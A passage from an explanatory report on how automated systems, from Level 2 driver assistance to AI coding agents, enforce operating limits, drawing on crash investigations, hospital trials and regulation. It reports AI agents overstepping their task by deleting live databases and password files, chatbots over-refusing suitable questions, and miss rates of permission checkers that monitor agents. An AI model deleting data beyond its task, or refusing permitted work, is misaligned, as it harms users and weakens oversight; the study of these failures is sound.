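In the Replit deletion of July 2025 and the PocketOS deletion of April 2026, both described earlier, the agents were working in a test area but had access to the company's real data. What mattered in both cases was which computer systems the agents could change, rather than any new roads or customers.

Neither deletion depended on a new model. The same agent could have made the same mistake without destroying anything of value if it had only had access to a test copy. A better model might make such mistakes less often, but a single one could still delete the live data.

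The agents' access determined how much a mistake could destroy, but the agents also had to choose a destructive action. The PocketOS agent, for example, could have stopped and asked about the failed login. A company can test an agent's behaviour only in a sample of situations, but it can enforce a limit on access in all of them, provided the limit has no gaps.

It is less clear who widened the domain in these cases. The users had given the agents work in a test environment and had not asked them to touch live data. The agents went beyond the task, and the way people had set up the systems made this possible. At PocketOS, the backups were on the same storage volume as the data, so a single action deleted both. As with the Zeebrugge ferry, each arrangement may have looked harmless to the person who made it.

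The PocketOS and Replit accounts are also weaker evidence than the crash reports. Most public information about PocketOS comes from its founder, and the Replit account comes mainly from the affected user and Replit's chief executive. In the Delray Beach investigation, the NTSB had video from the car and from a farm's security cameras, and could check the truck driver's recollections against the car's data. He thought an approaching vehicle had flickered its lights to let him cross, but the data showed that the Tesla's headlights had not changed.

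### From a mechanism to a rate

A good case report can establish how a particular design and a particular use led to harm. The Tesla crashes show that a driver could use Autopilot where trucks cross the road, that Autopilot could fail to recognise a truck, and that the driver might not notice in time. The second crash makes it less plausible that the first was a freak event. But no number of crashes can show how dangerous it is to use a system outside its domain unless we also know how often people do so without crashing.

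Suppose investigators sort all crashes that happen with a system switched on. Let N be the number of crashes and M the number of miles driven with the system on, inside or outside the domain. The relative risk of driving outside is

R = (N_outside / N_inside) / (M_outside / M_inside)

If half the crashes but only 10% of the miles driven are outside the domain, the risk per mile is nine times as high outside as inside. If half the miles are outside too, the risk is the same. Investigators usually know at most the share of crashes, and the driving studies described earlier give only rough estimates of the share of miles. Even when both are known, a higher crash rate outside the domain may reflect roads that are more dangerous for every driver, so the fair comparison is with people driving manually on the same roads.

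The crash counts are unreliable too. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. Most of the other carmakers reported fewer than 32 each. The gap doesn't show that Teslas are far more dangerous, because Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars transmitted, while Ford had not designed its data programmes to detect such crashes.

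Ford found out about the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB asked about it. The NTSB concluded that crashes involving Level 2 systems are "likely underreported" and that NHTSA's database of them is probably incomplete. If a carmaker never hears about a crash, the database can't include it, even when the police have investigated.

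Missing data can also hide automation's role in known crashes. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded BlueCruise's activity did not capture the crash. In Philadelphia, the module saved only the two seconds before the crash. Without Ford's help, the police and the NTSB could not have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

Tesla's reports may also be incomplete. Electrek writes that NHTSA suspects the company of under-reporting crashes related to poor visibility. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal crashes in federal filings and noted that redactions limit what the public can learn from such records. Even if a system was on during a crash, it may not have caused the crash, and the car may not have been outside the system's domain.

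Crashes are underreported, so the true number is higher than the database suggests, but we can't tell from this whether the missing ones happened mainly inside or outside the domain. The crashes investigators choose to examine also don't represent all crashes. The NTSB studies only a few and looks for lessons that apply more widely, so it may give more attention to crashes with an unusual or instructive cause than to ordinary ones.

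A company that runs its own fleet can more easily calculate a failure rate. Waymo can review its cars' routes and count the construction zones they passed safely as well as those they wrongly entered. A firm that logs its agents' actions could similarly count how often an agent with access to live data stopped after a failed login. Publishing those counts along with the accidents would let outsiders judge whether 13 wrongful entries or one deleted database reflects a common failure or a rare one.

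## What happens when a system enforces its own limits

Waymo suspended its freeway driving, but a company that can't suspend a service has to build its limits into the product. The product must then detect when conditions are outside its domain and respond usefully. Ford's geofence, for example, detected the type of road but not a stopped car on it.

A system that tries to detect use outside its limits can mistakenly interfere with use inside them (a false stop) or let use outside them continue (a missed exit). With the same information, a stricter detector usually produces fewer missed exits and more false stops.

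### Detecting location, visibility and meaning

A car or drone can enforce a location limit just by comparing its position with a map. Mistakes come mainly from a poor signal or an outdated map.

Limits on visibility are harder for a system to enforce, because glare or fog impairs the same camera that has to detect the problem. Tesla has updated the software that its Full Self-Driving system uses to detect a degraded view, and NHTSA is examining how well the update works and which cars can run it.

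A request in ordinary language gives a system nothing to measure. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets (numbered work items). The agent proposes deleting some of a colleague's files. The command looks much the same whoever owns the files. Software can look up the owner, but only the user knows whether the request was meant to cover other people's files.

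### Choosing a response

Once a system has detected an exit, it can warn the user, ask for permission, hand over control, refuse the action or stop altogether.

A warning is a soft limit, so it works only if people heed it. Asking for permission has the same weakness, and it also depends on the information in the question. Hsu and colleagues propose that an agent that needs approval for each important action should show the user the specific resource it is about to change. "Delete the volume that holds the live database?" is a much better question than "Run this command?"

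Handing over control requires someone who is ready to take it. Many drivers in Volvo's test-track experiments were looking straight at the obstacle and still crashed. Hsu and colleagues make a similar point about agents that work alone until they need help, calling the handoff "where the risk resides".

Refusing and stopping are hard limits, but they aren't automatically safe. A car that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle like the one the Ford in San Antonio hit, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. For agents that act without approval, Hsu and colleagues therefore want software to block actions outside the limits and the institution to define and test a safe state for the agent to fall back to.

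### A nearly hard stop in two hospitals

Hospitals provide a rare randomised test of a strict limit. Their ordering software warns clinicians about dangerous prescriptions, but clinicians often override the warnings. The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites override rates of 49% to 96%.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study in which clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. Almost all the overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, while most overrides of alerts about a patient's kidneys or age were not. Turning every alert into a hard limit would have blocked many good prescriptions too.

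In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stricter alert for orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. The alert, which Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

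The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new stop or to the usual practice of relying on pharmacists to intervene. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. With the stop, 111 of 194 alerts (57%) were successful, compared with 20 of 148 (14%) without it.

The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the group with the stop had received treatment late, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to IBTimes' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Sources disagree about whether the patients were harmed. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four were, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the stop "actually hurt people".

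If clinicians with the stop had behaved like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 of their 194 orders instead of 111. The stop changed about 85 orders and delayed treatment for four patients, or about one delay for every 21 changed orders. This ratio doesn't settle whether the stop did more good than harm, because the trial defined success as a change in prescribing rather than a bleed avoided.

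The software could recognise the drug pair but couldn't tell which patients needed both drugs, as some people with HIV do. A pharmacist can find out by calling the doctor, and the hospitals kept that arrangement after the trial.

The ethics board had at first rejected the study because it thought the stop would so obviously work that giving the control group only the usual pharmacist check would be unethical.

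### Learning to satisfy a warning

People can also learn to satisfy a limit without serving its purpose. IIHS describes a study led by Alexandra Mueller in which 14 people with no experience of partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car monitored attention only with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it showed a reminder, then sounded louder alerts, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

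The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Around half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. These were close to false stops, although a hand on the wheel doesn't prove the driver was watching the road.

Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% and escalations fell by 64%. In the ten seconds before and after the alerts, drivers increasingly looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel, so the fall in escalations did not show that they were paying more attention.

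Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts, so the study contains little evidence on how a lockout changes most people's behaviour. It also has no comparison group of drivers without reminders, who might have become even less attentive.

Although the reminders enforced attention rather than the boundary of the domain, a domain limit that relies on a proxy could fail in the same way. If an agent asks users to tick a box confirming that they have checked a database's name, some will learn to tick it without checking.

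### The Autopilot recall

Tesla had to strengthen these controls in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. Tesla conceded in its filing that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

The recall followed a long investigation. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency reports that it examined 956 crashes and set aside about half because Autopilot was off, another vehicle was at fault, the data were too thin or the crash was unrelated. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

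- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left the road where tyres had little grip, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

The low-grip crashes are the most relevant to domain, since Tesla advised against using Autopilot on slippery roads. A check on the driver's hands can't detect whether the road is slippery.

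Tesla sent the remedy over the air. According to the passage of the filing that Teslarati quotes, the remedy included checks when drivers used automatic steering outside controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and it suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to stay responsible for driving. Drivers could therefore still use the system on unsuitable roads, but under more supervision.

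In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall remedy was enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had the remedy. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that NHTSA ran tests with the cabin camera covered and could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

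Twenty crashes don't show that the remedy failed when there is no figure for miles driven. The warning test is better evidence, but it covers only one condition. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure how drivers behaved afterwards.

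### Removing a drone limit, and restricting a drug

A maker can also loosen a limit. For years, the Chinese company DJI blocked its drones from taking off in certain restricted zones, such as those around airports. In January 2025 it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, a change it had made in several European countries a year earlier.

DJI's old geofence also stopped some legitimate flights, because it could detect where a drone was but not whether its pilot had permission to fly there. A pilot with official permission to fly near an airport still had to get DJI to unlock the zone, which could delay the flight.

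Researchers could judge the change by counting how often DJI drones entered the former no-fly zones before and after January 2025, using the identification signals that American rules require most drones to broadcast. These counts would be a better measure than reports of drones near American airports, because airline pilots can rarely identify a drone's make.

Some drugs have much stricter limits. Isotretinoin, an acne medicine, can cause severe birth defects. Under an American programme that began in 2006, only registered pharmacies may dispense it, and only to registered patients. Patients who can become pregnant need a negative pregnancy test before each month's supply. Thalidomide, which also causes birth defects, has had similar controls in the United States since the FDA approved it in 1998.

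The programme can verify pregnancy status with a test, but it relies on patients' own reports about contraception, and some patients have become pregnant during treatment. The programme also doesn't restrict which diagnoses isotretinoin can be prescribed for, so a doctor can prescribe it off-label to a patient who meets every requirement.

The programme also showed how a hard limit can fail on a large scale. When the programme moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients, doctors and pharmacists couldn't log in. Patients who met all the conditions missed treatment because the system that checked those conditions had broken down.

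### Keeping a chatbot to its assigned purpose

Drones enforce a limit by checking a map, and pharmacies by checking a test result. A company that deploys a language model for one purpose usually writes the limit into the model's instructions and relies on the model to detect requests that fall outside it.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They gave 20 openly available models instructions for 21 narrow roles, listing what each role should and shouldn't do. For instance, an agent for booking medical appointments should refuse a mathematics question. They asked questions that suited the role, questions that were plainly off-topic, and off-topic questions that another model had rewritten to look relevant. The table gives results in English for five of the larger models.

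| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99% | 80% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 74% | 94% | 18% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 100% | 76% |

Qwen, Llama and Gemma together missed an average of 12% of the plain off-topic questions and 83% of the disguised ones. (The paper's introduction gives 70.72% for the disguised questions, but that number matches the increase between the two rates.)

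Mistral caught most of the disguised questions, but it also turned away more than a quarter of the suitable ones. Lei and colleagues combine acceptance and refusal into one score:

OS = 2AR / (A + R)

A is the share of suitable questions the model accepts, and R is the average of its two refusal rates. Mistral's combined score is 80 and Qwen's is 78, even though Mistral often refuses suitable questions and Qwen often answers questions it should refuse. A hospital and a shoe shop would probably choose different models, but the combined score wouldn't help either of them decide.

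Most customers don't disguise their questions, so 83% is not an estimate of how often the system fails in ordinary use. But people sometimes mix topics innocently. A patient booking an appointment might ask whether to stop taking a medicine before it, which resembles the disguised questions more than the plain ones.

Lei and colleagues improved the results by prompting the model to return to its instructions or to the core of the question. They report gains of up to 41% for Llama-3.3. The models they tested are from 2025, and newer ones may do better, though recent tests of coding agents suggest that the difficulty remains.

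### Telling an agent where its task ends

Coding agents sometimes go beyond a harmless request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents tested deleted the passwords.

Qu and colleagues tested whether a written limit helps by running 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the request stated what the user consented to. Claude Code never went out of scope when the request included this statement, but did so in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) when the statement was left out.

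That result comes from Claude Code running GLM-4.6, a model from another company. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. The researchers also picked these scenarios by hand. When they randomly varied other features, such as the wording and the number of distracting files, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Stating the scope seems to help, but the headline figure overstates the benefit on a typical task.

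The software around the model mattered more. In the main benchmark of 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Across the three models that ran in all four agents, the rates were 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands and 5.4% to 27.7% in the more permissive agents.

Asking didn't appear to reduce the share of tasks completed. OpenHands completed about 75% of its tasks, and the other agents completed 70% to 74%. The comparison slightly favours OpenHands, because Qu and colleagues left out its runs that timed out. They also ran the agents with permission checks switched off, so the rates describe what agents try to do when nothing else restrains them. A benchmark also doesn't measure whether users still read the questions when they get many in an afternoon.

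A user can ask for something that nobody has tested, so an agent can leave the validated conditions without going beyond the request. But the request is often the only boundary the agent has.

### Between approving everything and approving nothing

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Careful users would also accept most prompts if most actions were harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention. Still, users who refuse only about one prompt in 14 get little practice at refusing.

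Auto mode is a compromise between these prompts and the full auto-approve that experienced users often choose. It allows actions that can't do much damage, such as reading a file. A second model compares riskier actions with what the user asked for and blocks those that seem to exceed that request. The agent then looks for a safer method, and after repeated blocks it has to ask the user.

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With only 52 such cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise skip approval, not as a replacement for careful review of important systems.

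In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a request to clean up some proposed code changes doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history.

Yang and colleagues studied this problem in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They gave the agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded which actions the automatic checkers approved. They then resubmitted the same actions, adding one statement that specified which part of the system, whose objects and which component the user meant. The table shows the checkers' errors on the resubmitted actions.

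| Checker | Missed exits, original request | Missed exits, scope stated | False stops, original request | False stops, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, although chance could just about explain the drop in Codex's false stops. A stricter checker alone could not have reduced both. The checkers had mainly lacked information. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up.

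The miss rates for the original requests are much higher than Anthropic's 17%, mostly because the tasks were designed to leave the scope unclear. The rates also vary between runs. In three runs on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16.

A more capable checking model did not solve the problem. Replacing Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5 cut its misses from 10 to 1, but only because the new model refused to make the final judgement and the product treats a refusal as a block. The change also raised false stops from 23 to 134 on 224 legitimate actions from another benchmark.

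Some out-of-scope actions remained hard to detect even with the scope stated. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in the results of an earlier search. Averaged over several models in a common procedure, the checker missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without access to those results and 4% with it. Anthropic withholds such results from its checker because an attacker could plant instructions in them.

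A checker also has to act on what it detects. When the scope was stated, Codex's checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. It usually reasoned that the damage would be small or reversible.

Before any checker was involved, stating the scope in the request worked best. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with this statement, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. Claude Code reached the correct final result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. However, the statements were complete and correct because Yang and colleagues took them from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a busy user would leave things out.

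Models seem to follow written limits when the task doesn't conflict with them. They followed the limits poorly in Weissman and colleagues' medical tests, where the scenarios called for the advice the models had to avoid, and on the disguised questions in *OffTopicEval*.

### Weighing false stops against missed exits

Anthropic gives figures for two settings of the same checker. The fast first stage, used alone, blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of actions that go too far. Adding a slower second stage, which reviews only the actions the first stage flags, lowers the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raises the share of misses to 17%.

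Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 go beyond what the user wanted. (The 20 is an assumption.)

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False stops | 848 | 40 |
| Missed exits | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The stricter setting prevents about two missed exits at the price of about 808 extra false stops. To see when that is worthwhile, let c be the cost of a false stop, L the loss from a missed exit and π the share of actions that go too far. The stricter setting is better if

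L / c > (0.085 − 0.004) / (0.17 − 0.066) × (1 − π) / π

With π = 0.002, the right-hand side is about 390. If a false stop takes a minute of someone's time, the stricter setting is worthwhile when the average missed exit wastes more than about six and a half hours. An unwanted edit to a draft wastes less than that, but deleting a live database easily wastes more. The deletion at PocketOS caused an outage of more than 30 hours.

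The response to a false stop matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If the agent can find another method by itself in ten seconds, the threshold falls to about 65 minutes. In Strom's trial, a patient could lose three days of treatment because of a false stop, so a hospital needs a far more accurate detector or a quick way to reach someone who can override it.

A developer can use different settings for different actions. In Anthropic's usage data, 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, which would be 80 of the 10,000 here. If the developer applied the strict setting to those 80 and the lenient one to the rest, there would be about 47 false stops instead of 848. This assumes that the error rates are the same for both kinds of action, and that software can tell which actions are irreversible. Deleting a storage volume is easy to recognise, but to know whether the deletion is irreversible,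 the system also has to know whether the backups are on that volume.

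## Whether the user, the developer or the law should set the limits

In September 2017, after investigating the fatal Tesla crash in Williston, the NTSB asked the six carmakers that then had Level 2 systems to restrict those systems to the conditions they were designed for (recommendation H-17-41). Fortune (2017) reported that Tesla would evaluate the NTSB's recommendations. The other five carmakers later told the NTSB what they were doing about H-17-41, but Tesla had still sent no formal reply in 2020, when the NTSB published its report on another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California.

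Tesla told investigators that domain limits did not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It considered Autopilot safe on both divided and undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive and ready to take over.

This argument follows from how Level 2 is meant to work. The driver has to watch the road everywhere, and an attentive driver can correct the system's mistakes on an unsuitable road too. If this supervision is enough, disabling automated steering on a quiet country road removes a useful feature without making anyone safer.

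The NTSB replied that Tesla relied on drivers to always pay attention and to know the system well enough to choose suitable roads. People are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, so Tesla could foresee that some drivers would do neither. Level 2 cars could already detect what type of road they were on, so Tesla could have prevented much of the use its manual advised against.

The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers enforce such limits. NHTSA answered that it had no plans to do so and would act if it found a trend of safety defects.

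The NTSB repeated its view in its 2026 report on the two Ford crashes, noting that a geofence works whether or not drivers follow the manual. It also argued that warnings do little to keep drivers attentive, and that carmakers should design systems that keep them involved. For example, some cars let the driver and the system share the steering. These cars hold the centre of the lane less precisely, but their drivers stay more engaged.

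By 2020, the NTSB had investigated four crashes with Autopilot on. Two, in Williston and Delray Beach, happened on roads with cross traffic, which Autopilot was not designed for. The other two happened on freeways. In Mountain View, the car steered into the area between the main lanes and an exit and hit a damaged crash barrier at 71 mph while its driver was probably playing a phone game. In Culver City, California, a Tesla hit a parked fire truck at 31 mph, and its driver reported no injuries.

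A geofence based on road type would have kept Autopilot off in only the first two cases. The driver was inattentive in all four. Tesla was therefore right that driver attention matters everywhere, but the crashes also show why a carmaker can't count on it.

### Arguments for enforcing limits

Makers usually know more than users about what they have tested. Owners of the Ford cars could not have learned from the manual that the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at motorway speeds. People who use AI agents often know even less, because most developers publish no safety results for their agents. But a maker that knows the limits may have little reason to enforce them, since a product that works in more places is easier to sell.

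Other people may also bear the risk. Suppose that going outside the domain is worth v to the user and causes an expected loss of H, and that other people bear a share e of this loss. The user comes out ahead if

v > (1 − e)H

but the benefit exceeds the total loss only if v > H. Say a firm can save $20 of staff time by letting an agent work on a live database, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying data worth $50,000. The expected loss is $50. If customers would bear 70% of it, the firm's own share is only $15, so the firm gains from a decision that costs more than it is worth overall.

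The Ford crashes killed three people in other cars, none of whom had chosen to rely on BlueCruise. In Williston and Delray Beach, the people who died were the Tesla drivers. Their deaths matter just as much, but an argument based on harm to others applies less directly to them.

A third argument for enforcement is that warnings lose their effect, and there is good evidence that they do. Tesla drivers learned how to keep reminders from escalating, and clinicians override most alerts. But unenforced limits can still influence people, as the rise in prescribing after FDA approval suggests. A clear statement of what a maker has tested is therefore worth having even if the product doesn't enforce any limits.

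### Arguments against enforcing limits

Enforcing limits can prevent useful work. In the Quebec study, off-label prescriptions backed by strong evidence carried little or no clear extra risk, and a ban on off-label use would have blocked them too. The hospital trial of a nearly hard stop showed that a false stop can delay treatment a patient needs. These examples are reasons against enforcing the label as written, but a limit based on the evidence for each use would do less damage.

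Users may also know things the maker doesn't. The commuters in Salt Lake City chose to use automation less as driving conditions got worse. But most of the drivers tested in the Netherlands wrongly judged that an unmarked city road suited their Tesla's steering system.

These findings are compatible, because people can see rain or heavy traffic but can't see a weakness that only testing reveals. Similarly, an office worker knows which files belong to a colleague, but probably not how often an agent confuses two databases. Users are therefore well placed to judge the circumstances of a task, and makers to judge the system's weaknesses.

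Another objection is that enforcement gives the maker power over a product someone else has bought. A company could use safety as an excuse to charge customers for wider use, or to refuse to unlock a function that a competitor's product needs. Even without such motives, DJI had the final say over unlocking its drones, and later over removing the geofence. The objection is a good reason to make companies justify their limits and let users appeal, but a weaker reason to have no limits.

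Limits can also become outdated. The NTSB concluded that the Fords' emergency braking probably could not handle a stationary car when travelling at highway speed at night, but that a new American safety standard covers such situations. A speed cap based on the 2022 cars could therefore be too strict for later ones. A maker can easily relax a software limit after new tests, but it is harder to correct what thousands of drivers believe about an earlier version.

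Together, these arguments favour hard limits where software can measure the boundary reliably, a mistake could seriously harm other people, and a false stop does little harm. A geofence for hands-free driving meets all three conditions. The case is much weaker for a medical chatbot that has to guess the purpose of a question, especially if refusing to answer could leave someone without help.

### Who is responsible under current rules

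Existing laws divide the responsibility differently, and none of them leaves it entirely to one party.

| Rules | Who defines the boundary | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules on assisted driving | The carmaker, with review by an approval authority | The system stops assisting if it detects that it has crossed the boundary |
| US oversight of Level 2 driving | The carmaker | No federal rule requires the system to stop, but NHTSA can act on a defect |
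| EU AI Act | The provider, by stating an intended purpose | A business that changes the purpose to a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties |
| US medical device law | The maker, usually with review by the FDA | A doctor may go ahead, but the maker generally needs permission to market the new use |

The UN rules come closest to what the NTSB asked for in 2017. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It took effect in September 2024, and countries that apply it use it to approve new vehicle types. Carmakers must guard against misuse they can reasonably foresee. When the system detects that it has crossed one of its boundaries, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a way the driver can manage. If it detects a boundary ahead, it must tell the driver in good time.

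The carmaker must also document any declared boundary the system can't detect, and convince the approval authority that the system is still safe. Saying that the driver decides where to use the system would not be enough.

However, the system only has to "aim to" detect its boundaries, wording that the regulation uses for requirements a system can't always meet. The carmaker also decides which boundaries to declare, so it could avoid a road-type limit by declaring the system designed for every road. It would then have to persuade the authority that the system is safe on all of them.

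Regulation 171's speed rules would have affected BlueCruise. They forbid a setting that lets drivers always exceed the detected speed limit by a chosen margin, whereas Ford allowed a margin of up to 20 mph. When the limit drops, the system must lower its maximum speed to match, although it may let the driver reject the change. In the Philadelphia work zone, the car would have had to slow to 45 mph if it had recognised the signs and the driver had not intervened.

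### Wider permission for assisted and automated driving

A law can also widen a domain. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed changes to Regulation 171 that would let cars perform manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), drivers could take their hands off the wheel during such manoeuvres on motorways, but would have to keep them on it elsewhere, including in towns. ETSC, a European road safety organisation, considers the change risky.

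The working party sent the changes to a UN vote in June 2026. According to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but feared the changes would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. If drivers treat a Level 2 car as if it needed no supervision, the changes increase its reach and autonomy without a matching increase in what it can handle alone.

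Fully automated driving has separate rules because there is no driver to supervise the car. The new UN regulation requires it to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. UN News reports that manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The regulation was approved in June but was not yet in force in early December 2026, because governments have six months to object from 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after its approval.

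The European Union also has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which limit the vehicles to listed types of use. Approval does not require national governments to designate areas, routes or parking facilities for them. A company's vehicle may therefore meet the technical rules but have nowhere to operate.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of getting them approved before sale under the UN system, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. In 2020, NHTSA replied to the NTSB, which had asked it to evaluate whether using Autopilot outside the conditions it was designed for posed an unreasonable risk. The Autopilot recall came more than three years later.

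In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the US transport department for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including how to reduce misuse and set maximum speeds that reflect what each system can do. The department's existing policy covered only higher levels of automation. IIHS and Consumer Reports had begun to rate Level 2 systems, but they sometimes disagreed about the same car.

### When a user becomes the provider

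The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bases a provider's duties on the intended purpose of its system. That purpose includes the context and conditions of use the provider describes in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must also assess reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

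A business can become the provider of an AI system by changing the system's purpose. If a company buys a general-purpose chatbot not classified as high-risk and sets it up to rank job applicants, the chatbot becomes a high-risk system and the company takes on the provider's duties. These include managing risks, keeping technical records and arranging human oversight. A business also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk, or sells one under its own name.

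A substantial modification is a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that either alters the assessed purpose or affects whether the system still complies with the Act. A new tool or permission does not necessarily qualify. Giving a recruitment agent a calendar tool to book interviews may not affect its compliance. If the agent is allowed to reject applicants without a person checking, however, the human oversight described in the assessment may no longer exist, and the company would probably need a new assessment. The legal test depends on the effect of the change, so it can work only if someone notices that effect.

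This arrangement places responsibility on whoever changes the use, but it has a weakness. The original provider normally has to help the new one comply, for instance by supplying information, but it can avoid much of this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A developer could therefore write a narrow purpose into its terms, leave the software open to almost any use, and let customers bear the consequences. Small firms may also not realise that they have become providers.

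The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

The idea of a fixed purpose is especially hard to apply to medical language models. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt examine this problem under the EU's separate law on medical devices. In their example, a maker intends a model to help general practitioners identify suspected lung cancer in patients aged 40 to 85. One doctor asks it whether an X-ray shows signs of cancer, and another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, an infection that can look similar. The second request moves the model towards diagnosing lung disease in general, even though neither doctor has changed the software.

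Makers of devices usually define the purpose first and then work out the risks. Onitiu and colleagues propose that makers of medical language models also work backwards. The makers would consider who might use the model, what tasks those people might give it and what errors it might make, and then define a purpose they can support with evidence. This would produce a more realistic statement of purpose, but the model might still fail to recognise prompts outside that purpose, as language models often do.

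### Approving changes in advance

American medical device law addresses another part of the problem, that AI products change faster than regulators can review them. When a maker asks the FDA to approve a device, it can also ask for approval of a plan for future changes. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the maker follows the plan, it doesn't need a new submission for each change.

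For example, the maker of a tool that detects collapsed lungs might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan would specify the number of test images and the accuracy the new version must reach. If the new version falls short, the maker can't release it under the plan. Extending the tool to detect tumours would usually be a new intended use, which needs its own review.

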